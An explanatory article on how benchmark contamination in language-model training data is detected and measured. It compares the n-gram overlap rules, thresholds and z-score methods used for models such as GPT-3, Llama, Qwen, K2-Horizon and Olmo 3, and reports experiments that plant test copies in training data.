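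Using this rule, *Infini-gram* removed about 614,000 of the 29 million GitHub documents in RedPajama, an open training corpus, but none of its 476 million pages from Common Crawl. The rule suited the paper's goal of removing near-duplicates of its evaluation data, which consisted of whole documents. For a benchmark of short questions, a count of zero would be almost no evidence of how many questions had leaked.

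### The recipes behind the older figures

The table lists these choices for the best-known models up to 2024, as Zhang et al. and Singh et al. describe them. Filtering here means removing documents before training, and measuring means labelling test items.

| Model | Purpose | What has to match | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Filtering | 13 tokens, ignoring runs that occur more than 10 times | One match |
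| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Measuring | 8 to 13 tokens, depending on the benchmark | One match, though accounts differ |
| PaLM (Google) | Measuring | 8 tokens | n-gram share over 70% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Measuring | More than 10 tokens, with up to 4 mismatches | Token share, with 80% as "dirty" |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Measuring | Any of three random 50-character strings | One match |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | Filtering | 13 tokens, plus a common subsequence of at least 60% of the shorter text | Both conditions |
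| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | Measuring | 13 tokens | One match |
| Apple Intelligence (Apple) | Filtering | 4 to 13 tokens, unless in common use | One match |

It is unclear which rule GPT-3's overlap check used, because specialists describe it inconsistently, even though it is one of the most widely cited checks. Zhang and colleagues list its measurement as binary. Singh and colleagues first describe it the same way, but when they define their own scores, they credit OpenAI with the token share. These are different rules, so an ordinary reader has little chance of knowing what GPT-3's percentages mean.

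A 100-token item with 40 consecutive tokens in the corpus counts as overlapping under the one-match rules for GPT-3 and Qwen2 and as clean under the rules for PaLM and Llama 2. Under the GPT-4 method, it has about a 66% probability of being counted as overlapping. Methods that use the same window length can also differ. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of Gopher and OPT-IML both used 13 tokens, but that Gopher's used the share of n-grams that matched, while OPT-IML's needed only one match.

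Alibaba sensibly used two rules for one model. Filtering out too many documents shrinks the training set, so Alibaba required strong evidence before it discarded one. It could remove test items on weaker evidence when it built the clean subset, because wrongly removing an item only makes the subset smaller. Such a rule can still distort the comparison if the items it removes are easier or harder than the rest, as the LSAT result for GPT-4 suggests.

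### decon and K2-Horizon

Newer tools try to solve the problem of stock phrases by giving each n-gram a weight. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, built a program called decon for its Olmo 3 models and released it for others to use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on those models, gives the score as

O = (sum of idf(x) over the item's n-grams that also occur in the training passage) / (sum of idf(y) over all the item's n-grams).

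Idf stands for inverse document frequency, a weight that falls as the number of documents containing the n-gram rises. If every n-gram had the same weight, O would be the ordinary n-gram share. Suppose that in the example sentence "this is a" has a weight of 1, "is a fake" and "for showing how" each have a weight of 4, and the seven 3-grams that do not match each have a weight of 7. The score is then 9/58, or about 16%, compared with an n-gram share of 30%. This weighting does not need a list of exempt phrases, and it still counts common phrases, but with less weight.

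The program splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, the passage the question refers to. It then builds an index that maps each n-gram to the benchmark items that contain it. Benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora, so the index fits in memory and the program can scan the training documents one at a time.

This method samples a document's n-grams in order instead of looking up every one. When a sampled n-gram is in the index, it examines the neighbouring text to see how far the match continues. A program that looks up every k-th n-gram will find any copied run of at least n + k − 1 tokens, but may miss a shorter one. This is safer than the sampling OpenAI used for GPT-4, because a developer who knows k can work out how long a copy must be to guarantee that the search finds it.

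When the program finds a candidate, it first scores the question alone. It scores the answer and the passage only if the question's score is high enough to make an overlap possible.

The K2 Team used decon in 2026 to clean the training data for its K2-Horizon models. It raised the window for questions from five tokens to eight, so a match needs a longer piece of identical text. Short items have to match more closely than long ones, because a chance match makes up a larger part of a short item. A document scores lower if it contains the question without the rest of the item. The team also added a stage that removes the whole document, not just the matching text, if the score is 0.85 or more.

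The team scanned all its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. These 18 make up 27 entries in its list because some consist of several tests. The team removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, where a match is one training document paired with one benchmark item. These totals exclude a further 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents from two sources that the team had not finished cleaning.

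| Benchmark | Matches | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 |
| ARC-Easy | 8,417 | 4,516 |
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 |
| Codeforces | 3,826 | 3,730 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 |
| HumanEval+ | 353 | 341 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 |

Most of the matches, about 172,000, score 0.95 or more, so a somewhat higher cut-off would have changed the total little. A lower cut-off might have changed it more, but the published figures don't include scores below 0.85. The zero for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, therefore means only that no document reached the cut-off. The corpus could still contain material from the test.

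MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, account for 85% of the matches. MMLU has fewer than 16,000 questions, so there were more than seven matches per question on average. Some questions must have appeared in many documents, but the totals do not show whether most did or only a few hundred. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has more than five matches for each document removed, which suggests that many of those documents were collections of test questions.

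About two-thirds of the removed documents came from four datasets. For one of these, the team had another model write texts about data science based on retrieved web documents. These synthetic texts also contained benchmark questions.

None of this gives an overlap percentage in the sense of the GPT-4 report. The K2 Team measured the share of training documents with a match, which was at most 0.026% in any of its datasets. But a corpus of billions of documents could contain every question in a benchmark and still have a lower rate. The share of MMLU questions with at least one match would be more informative, and the team could probably calculate it from the same search.

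The team removed matches only for the benchmarks it reported, which is defensible because those are the scores it asks readers to trust. However, it also found matches for other benchmarks in the scan and left them in, so the K2-Horizon models may have an advantage on those. Anyone who later tests the models on one of these benchmarks should first check how much of it appears in the training data. The team has made this possible, which is unusual, by releasing the training data it built and the code it used.

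### Other recipes of 2026

Three smaller projects made different choices. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng for robots and vehicles. The team also weights n-grams by rarity, but with a window of five. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 13,565 training tasks for agents that use the command line. For *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) trained a very small model on a single graphics processor and documented each step.

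| Project | What has to match | Rule | Data searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 8 tokens, weighted by rarity | Score of at least 0.85 | All training data | 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents |
| IronLLM | 5-grams, weighted by rarity | Combined score of at least 0.8, or answer score of at least 0.5 | Pretraining data | Scores on full and clean sets for 8 benchmarks |
| Tmax | 13 tokens | One match | Descriptions of its own training tasks | 0.0% on two benchmarks |
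| L20-Edu | 13-gram, then common subsequence | Subsequence ratio of at least 0.60 | Second stage of pretraining | 23 examples removed |

Yang and colleagues combine the question and the answer in one formula:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

An item counts as contaminated if this score reaches 0.8 or if the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5, and people review the borderline cases. If the answer overlap is below 0.2, the score cannot reach 0.8, however closely the question matches. For example, if a web page contains the whole question word for word but not the answer, the score is 0.75 and the item counts as clean unless a reviewer decides otherwise. Yang and colleagues may have intended this, since a question without its answer helps the model less. But a one-match rule would count the same item as overlapping, as would Li's rule if the ratio is taken over the shorter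 text.

For the examples used in fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues also searched by meaning, which can find reworded questions that share no n-gram with the original. They publish the model's scores before and after removing the items that either search found. On GSM8K, the model scored 78.6 on the full set and 76.9 on the clean one, so the estimated gain from overlap was 1.7 points. They do not say how many items they removed from each benchmark, so a reader cannot tell whether that gain came from a few items or from half the test.

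The zero for Tmax comes from a search that compared only task descriptions, so it would not find a shared solution or test file. Ivison and colleagues checked version 2.0 of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. They did not repeat the check for version 2.1, on which they report many of their results, because it modifies version 2.0. The zero also applies only to the tasks they wrote. They used these tasks to train existing models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and did not search those models' earlier training data.

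Ivison and colleagues also calculate their percentages out of the number of training tasks, which is unusual. They report a 0.5% overlap between TerminalTraj, another team's dataset, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, meaning that 0.5% of about 5,500 training tasks, or fewer than 30, share a run of 13 tokens with the benchmark. Those tasks could all match the same benchmark task or each match a different one, so the share of the benchmark that overlaps could be much larger than 0.5%.

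Li's method, which is close to the one Alibaba used to filter the data for Qwen2, uses 13-grams to find candidates and a subsequence ratio of 0.60 to confirm them. Of the 23 examples it removed, 11 matched ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and six each matched HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Li calls the check an engineering control, not a proof that no contamination remains. It covered only the last 3 billion of the 13 billion pretraining tokens.

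## How much does the choice of method change the result?

Changing a single setting can move an overlap figure from more than half of a benchmark to almost none of it. *QCBench* (2025) introduces 350 quantitative chemistry questions and checks them for overlap using 4-grams. At a threshold of 0.5, the check labels 191 questions (55%) as suspect, and at 0.8 it labels one. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) found similar sensitivity when counting training documents instead of test items. Under Llama 2's definition with a window of six, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% cut the share of flagged documents from 76% to 43% for one test.

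Different methods sometimes give similar percentages. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) applied its own method to Llama 2 and flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag and 8.7% of MMLU, compared with the 8.4% and 11% that Meta had reported. But two methods can flag the same number of items without flagging the same ones, and researchers can't tell from a percentage which setting is right. They need other evidence that an item is contaminated.

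### Judging a method by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues ran four methods (n-gram share, token share, token share after skipgram matching, and longest match) on 13 benchmarks. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, and they could search the training data of seven models: four sizes of Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 12 billion. Nobody knew which items had leaked, so they used the models' scores to judge the methods. They assumed that a good method flags the items on which the model has an advantage.

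They measured the advantage by the estimated performance gain (the full score minus the clean score), which can also be written as

gain = share of items flagged × (score on flagged items − score on clean items).

A handful of leaked items therefore can't produce a large gain, however well the model does on them.

The gain depends on the threshold, and the largest gain often comes from a threshold that leaves very few clean items, where chance plays a large part. Singh and colleagues therefore chose the threshold with the highest z-score,

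z = gain / (σ/√N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, so that σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. Three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Items flagged | Score, clean subset | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 50% | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
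| 10% | 500 | 55% | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 200 | 55% | 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The z-score is highest at the 30% threshold. The 5% threshold gives twice the gain, but its clean score comes from only 100 questions. The other two thresholds give the same gain, and the z-score is higher for the one that flags fewer items.

Singh and colleagues also plotted the gain against the share of items flagged as they lowered the threshold, and called this the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, or ConTAM. While the line rises, the model does better on the newly flagged items than on those still counted as clean. When the line falls, the newly flagged items are mostly false positives. The plots help prevent reading too much into a single z-score. On the MATH benchmark, for example, the gain was significant for the 7-billion-parameter Llama but not for the 13-billion one, although their curves were nearly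 the same.

### Longest match against the other scores

Seven models and 13 benchmarks gave 91 pairs to test. The table shows how many of the seven models had a significant gain under each method.

| Benchmark | n-gram share | Token share | Token share with skipgrams | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard (23 hard reasoning tasks) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
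| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, with three benchmarks at zero throughout | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

Measuring overlap by the longest match made the most difference on mathematics, code and MMLU. Word problems contain many phrases such as "to make every square inch of the", which raise the share of overlapping tokens without producing a long match.

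Longest match was not the best method on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, its average z-score was 10.3, against 12.6 for n-gram share. Singh and colleagues suspect the format is responsible. Models are scored on HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities they assign to the possible endings, so any fragment of the correct ending in the training data may help a little, including the short fragments that longest match ignores. The researchers doubt that such fragments should count as contamination.

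The estimated gains for the largest Llama model were about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models they were roughly 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers had underestimated the effect in many prominent releases. OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4 on HumanEval, for instance, was only 1.42 points, but GPT-4 was a much stronger model trained on other data, so the difference can't all be attributed to OpenAI's method.

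### Window size, minimum count and skip budget

Singh and colleagues tried windows of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and eight was best in almost every case. On PIQA, 67.9% of items had some overlap with Llama 1's training data at a window of eight, but only 33.8% did at ten. Flagging the items missed at ten had raised the estimated gain, so they were not just noise. These results are evidence against the 13-token window that Alibaba, Writer and many others used. Singh and colleagues did not test windows shorter than eight, so these results don't apply to those windows, such as the five-token one in IronLLM.

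Similarly, setting a minimum count above one either made no difference or left out items on which the model had an advantage. This test covered n-gram share. For longest match, a minimum count is hard to define because a long run may occur once while the eight tokens in the middle of it occur ten times.

Raising the skip budget from zero to five mismatched tokens raised the scores of individual items, in one case on MATH by 0.54, but hardly changed their order, with rank correlations of at least 0.978 on every benchmark. Only the order matters if a developer chooses the threshold after scoring the items. With a fixed threshold, the higher scores can change how items are classified. For example, an item that moved from 0.30 to 0.84 would become "dirty" under Llama 2's 80% rule.

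### Why the best threshold varied

The best thresholds were far lower than those developers had been using. With longest match on the Llama models, the best thresholds were 5–6% for Big Bench Hard, 8–9% for MMLU and about 20% for MATH. The highest for any method was 40%, for token share on Natural Questions, while Google had used 70% for PaLM.

Part of the variation comes from the benchmarks. A threshold has to be high enough to exclude a test's stock phrases, and some tests have more of them than others. Item length matters too, since an eight-token match is 5% of a 160-token item and 20% of a 40-token one.

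Models also differ in how much they gain from seeing a fragment of a test item in training. In one GSM8K problem, a boy has to assemble 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest text in the training data mentioned 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, so the item scored only 0.115. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one problem proves nothing, but they saw the same pattern across GSM8K, where larger models gained from items that looked like false positives for smaller ones. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the smaller Llama models gained more, probably because the larger ones had less room to improve.

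The best thresholds had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across models on the same benchmark, against 0.1 between benchmarks. One threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every benchmark, but a separate fixed threshold for each benchmark might work almost as well as choosing one for each model.

Singh and colleagues recommend measuring overlap with several methods, or with longest match if there is time for only one. They advise using z-scores and a plot to choose a threshold for each benchmark, publishing that threshold with the percentage of items flagged and the gain, and reading some of the flagged items.

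### How Meta applied the method to Llama 3

Meta had already done some tuning of its overlap measures for earlier models. *Llama 2* (2023) repeated its search with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens and reported the longest at which a benchmark still seemed to benefit from contamination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) largely followed Singh and colleagues. It scored each test item by the share of its tokens that were part of 8-grams also found in the training data, then chose for each benchmark the threshold that showed the largest significant performance gain from contamination across three model sizes.

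| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Meta gave no figures for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval or MBPP. It explained that 8-gram overlap was so high, even at higher thresholds, that it could not get a good estimate of the gain. Singh and colleagues, using longest match, found significant gains on MMLU and HumanEval for all seven of their models. Longest match might also have given Meta usable estimates for some of these tests, but Llama 3's training data was different, so the outcome is hard to predict.

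The 41-point gain on Big Bench Hard is large but unreliable. The 405B model scored 85.9% on the benchmark, so if the gain refers to the same score, the model averaged only about 45% on the clean items, which make up one-twentieth of the test. Big Bench Hard mixes tasks as different as evaluating logical expressions and sorting words, and the clean items may come mostly from a few unusually hard tasks. Singh and colleagues warn that their method fails when nearly all items are flagged.

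Meta's rule makes this situation more likely because it selects the threshold with the largest significant gain, whereas Singh and colleagues select the one with the highest z-score. In the example of 1,000 questions, where a z-score of 2 is just enough for significance, a developer using Meta's rule would choose the 5% threshold and report 90% overlap and a gain of 10 points. A developer using the highest z-score would report 20% overlap and a gain of 5 points from the same data and answers.

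### Are the estimated gains real?

Overlapping items may simply be easier. A question about a famous event shares more text with the web than one about an obscure event, and a model is more likely to answer it correctly even if the question was not in its training data. The low thresholds make this concern more serious. At 5%, a single run of eight matching tokens is enough to flag an item of 150 tokens. Those eight tokens could come from a reworded copy of the item, but they could equally match because the topic is common.

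Singh and colleagues concede that their evidence is correlational and that a search through enough methods could favour one that flags easy items. They reply that such a method would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. This reasonably answers the charge that longest match came out ahead because it flags easy items, but it doesn't show that the size of any particular gain is correct. They say that training the model again without the overlapping text would settle the matter but was too expensive.

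Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, found a cheaper way to check. They used the Hubble models, which come in pairs. The two models in a pair have the same training, except that one also saw test items at known rates, so its twin shows what the score should have been. Wei and colleagues built test sets in which 30% of the items had leaked, applied the rule of the highest z-score, and compared the corrected score with the twin's. These are the typical errors on MMLU, in points:

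| Leaked items | Error with no correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The rule helped when contamination was heavy but hurt when it was light. When the leaked items were easy, the correction was off by about 15 points, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway and the true gain was close to zero. For randomly leaked items on PIQA and HellaSwag, the rule was worse than no correction at every number of copies. In most settings it flagged about 60% of the items, twice the true share.

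This is the best available test of the rule, but it does not test exactly what Meta did. Wei and colleagues had no n-gram scores and ranked items by the probability the model assigned to their text. A model tends to assign high probability to text on subjects it has learned well, so their scores may favor easy items more strongly than n-gram matches do. Repeating the experiment with n-gram scores would be very useful, and the Hubble models make it possible.

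For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI ran midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, twice on 100 billion tokens, once with overlapping documents removed and once with them left in. Removing the overlap substantially lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. The search for overlap had also found a complete leak of GSM8K, but the model scored slightly better on that test with the leaked copies removed. The institute cites another team's explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

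Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the institute removed every split of each benchmark, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from less training on similar questions. Still, the GSM8K result shows that a search can correctly detect a leaked test even when the leak adds nothing to the score. A method tuned to find gains would classify those matches as false positives.

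Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of method. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 69 models, some of which could have seen GSM8K and some of which were too old to have seen it. One way of averaging the results gave an effect of +1.724 on a log-odds scale and another gave −0.777, because the older group was small and its models were much weaker. The effect was stable, at +0.248, only with a benchmark for which the two groups had similar ability.

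### The cost of choosing the threshold afterwards

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also inflates the result. If a developer tried 20 unrelated thresholds on a test where contamination had no effect, at least one would give a z-score above 2 about 37% of the time. The real risk is lower, because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same items. The z-score formula lowers the risk further, because it overstates the error by treating the clean subset as separate from the whole benchmark. But Singh and colleagues searched over methods and settings as well as thresholds, which they acknowledge can make insignificant results look like findings.

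Chance can't explain average z-scores of around 10 on Big Bench Hard and HellaSwag. It is a more plausible explanation for HumanEval and MBPP, where the average z-scores with longest match were 2.6 and 2.3. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its 18-point gain is less certain than the 25-point gain on Big Bench Hard. A developer could remove most of the bias in these gains by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half.

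Another option is to choose the threshold without looking at the model's scores. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two trained annotators labelled 180 claims as contaminated or not. A threshold of about 0.6 agreed best with their labels, with an accuracy of 75.6% for one similarity measure and 82.2% for another. Labelling takes work, and the annotators have to decide what counts as contamination, but a search for large gains can't inflate a threshold chosen this way.

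Tuning the threshold for each model also changes what an overlap percentage means. On TriviaQA, the best threshold was 23% for the smallest Llama model and 13% for the next to largest. Singh and colleagues searched the same corpus for both, so the two models would get different percentages for identical overlap. Meta avoided this within the Llama 3 family by using one threshold for all three sizes.

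Meta's contamination figure of 1% for MATH doesn't mean that Llama 3 saw only 1% of the problems. Meta writes that low thresholds gave high levels of contamination on MATH but no gain. A rival model with a reported 20% under a fixed rule might have seen fewer of the problems. Publishing the threshold, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would let readers see that two percentages are not comparable, but it wouldn't let them convert one into the other.

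### Results on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison on newer models, so the case for longest match and an 8-token window still rests mainly on results from Llama 1 and Pythia. Later studies confirm that thresholds matter a lot and that contamination can raise scores. They also show that the gain depends on when in training it is measured. Singh and colleagues left that question open because they tested only pretrained models.

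*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) exposed small Qwen2.5 models to test items early in a further round of pretraining. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose sharply, then fell back to that of a model that had not seen the test items. Fine-tuning on the task restored the advantage, and for the smallest model the gap reached 4%. A developer that measured the gain just before fine-tuning could have found none.

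*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added the test items to the pretraining data and got a different result. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training split made no difference to the test score when the model had seen ten copies of the test. With more copies, fine-tuning lowered the score, apparently because the model forgot what it had memorised. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold for a frontier model, but both are reasons to measure the gain on the model that people will use.

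Practice has only partly changed. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), which shares an author with the study by Singh and colleagues, used 8-grams and longest match but took its 70% threshold from PaLM. That is at least three times any threshold that had worked best for longest match. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search with windows of both 8 and 13 words and the same cut-offs for every benchmark. Ivison and colleagues kept to 13 tokens for Tmax, reasoning that a longer window produces fewer spurious matches. It does, but the evidence from Llama 1 suggests that it also misses real ones.

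Unlike most papers, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) retrained a model without the overlapping text to check whether contamination explained the benefit of a new data filter. It removed the 0.13% of training documents that shared 13 consecutive words with any of 12 benchmarks. The filter's benefit remained, so long verbatim copies do not explain it, though shorter or edited copies could have stayed in the data.

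The term "estimated performance gain" has also been used for figures that nobody measured. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, report gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points on MMLU and credit the method to Singh and colleagues. They calculated these gains as accuracy × share of items flagged × 0.4. This assumes that a model's score on flagged items exceeds its score on clean ones by 40% of its overall accuracy, whereas the original method is meant to measure that difference.

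## What does text matching miss, and which training data should be searched?

A better window or threshold makes an overlap figure more useful but doesn't solve two problems. Many text sequences shared by a benchmark and a corpus don't come from a leak, and a leaked question may share no long sequence with the original.

### Four kinds of match

Zhang and colleagues sorted the matches they found in The Pile into four types.

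| Type | Benchmark | Matching text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | MMLU | A claim that "normal subgroup" is a relation that carries over from K to H to G |
| Quotation | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | A line from the last chapter of Charlotte Brontë's *Villette* |
| Stock phrase | HumanEval | A list pairing the words "zero" to "nine" with their digits |
| Long identifier | EntityDataImputation (gaps in database records) | The full product name of a Nikon camera lens |

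Most people use "contamination" to mean only the first type, and even that type is hard to recognise. The MMLU claim is a well-known mistake in algebra, so a textbook could discuss it without copying the benchmark. Training on that textbook would still teach a model the answer.

The effect of the other types depends on the task. Training on *Villette* probably helps a model answer questions about the plot, while training on a news site probably helps much less on CivilComments, where the model has to judge whether readers' comments are toxic. A 40% overlap of news quotations could therefore matter less than a 2% overlap of questions with their answers. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single statistic can capture these differences and suggest that researchers develop finer ones.

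### Copies in other words

Text matching also misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. A German version of an English exam question shares almost no n-grams with the original, but a multilingual model can learn the answer from either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shuo Yang and others, which found that much overlap can remain after filtering with OpenAI's methods.

Synthetic data makes it more common for text matching to miss overlap. A developer may ask a model to rewrite existing problems or write new ones like them, and some of the originals may come from a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that datasets derived from benchmarks can contaminate a model without any exact match.

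A developer has to search by meaning to find copies that text matching misses. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are. This search can find candidates, but someone still has to decide whether two similar texts pose the same problem or only share a subject.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

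Spiesberger and colleagues carried out the most detailed search of this kind. They embedded all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct, along with 1% samples of the pretraining and midtraining data. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar training texts and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. A harder training problem also counted as a duplicate if solving it would solve the test item.

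The newest version of the study, from November 2026, reports duplicates for every item in MBPP, the set of short Python problems, and for 76% of CodeForces, down from 78% in the earlier version. The Allen Institute for AI had tried seriously to filter its data, but its text search was not designed to find these duplicates.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less surprising given that an entry-level programmer can solve these problems and that the judge treated adding the numbers from 1 to n and adding them from n down to 1 as the same task. Any large collection of code will contain many such exercises, whether or not anyone has copied MBPP.

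The CodeForces figure depends more on how a duplicate is defined. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 28% of the benchmark when they checked only the most similar text for each problem, and passed three-quarters only when they checked the top 100. The judge also had broader instructions for CodeForces, which were to decide whether seeing the training problem could help solve the test problem, with a final check for whether it supplied an important algorithmic insight. Few people would say that a human contestant who had prepared by studying such a problem had seen the test.

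Other features of the search make the figures too low, since it covered only 1% of the pretraining text and its judge tended to miss duplicates. In a comparison with human labels, the judge rejected 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but wrongly accepted only 4% of the pairs in which the training problem was a special case of the test problem. Still, the 76% is best read as the share of problems for which the corpus contains something close enough to study from.

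### How much do semantic duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They used MBPP, the murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rewritten copies are new stories with the same solution and some altered clues for MuSR, and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

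| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Rewritten copies, seen half | Rewritten copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

Exact copies helped more than rewritten ones on ZebraLogic and on the seen half of MBPP. Paraphrased puzzles hardly helped, and when the researchers also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, accuracy fell to 28%. On MuSR, it made no difference whether the copies were exact. Rewritten copies seem to have helped more than exact ones on the unseen half of MBPP, but the gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

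The MuSR result shows that rescoring can miss most of the gain from leaked test items. A developer who had trained on the exact copies, found every one, and removed the matching test items would get a full score of 87.6% and a clean score of 87.3%, for an estimated performance gain of 0.3 points. But the copies had raised the score by more than 21 points. Rescoring measures only how much better a model does on the leaked items than on the rest, so it misses any benefit that spreads to the whole test.

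Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on a similar benchmark. After the MuSR training, for example, scores on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on True Detective and might have had to improve much more before its score rose. The pattern did not hold for MBPP. Training on rewritten copies of its items raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program.

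Training on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates of them did not improve scores, and on ZebraLogic it lowered them. The gains therefore did not come just from training on the same subject.

These experiments exposed models to far more duplicates than they would normally get. For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained three models for ten passes through the data. The table shows each model's advantage, in points, over the same model fine-tuned on clean data.

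| Model | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

For Olmo, part of the advantage from contamination on unseen items arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The Qwen results are more convincing because both clean models improved and the contaminated ones still beat them. Both Qwen models did about as well on the unseen items when trained on exact copies as when trained on rewritten ones.

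The amount of duplication in the experiment is realistic for MBPP, but perhaps not for MuSR. Beginners' programming exercises are very common, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's post-training data. The fine-tuning set included four duplicates for each of 125 items, so duplicates of this one benchmark made up 5% of the set. The experiment shows what happens if a benchmark is as widely duplicated as MBPP, and most specialised benchmarks probably aren't.

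### Planting copies of MATH in pretraining

Fine-tuning comes late, when a model can already do a lot. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added test items to the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on filtered web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, and the models had to write out their answers.

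Scores hardly changed with ten copies or fewer, rose sharply at around 100, and reached the ceiling at the highest numbers of copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. One hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text, a far larger share than any benchmark is likely to have in a frontier model's corpus.

A model's error in predicting the reference solutions was much more sensitive than its score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

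L = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

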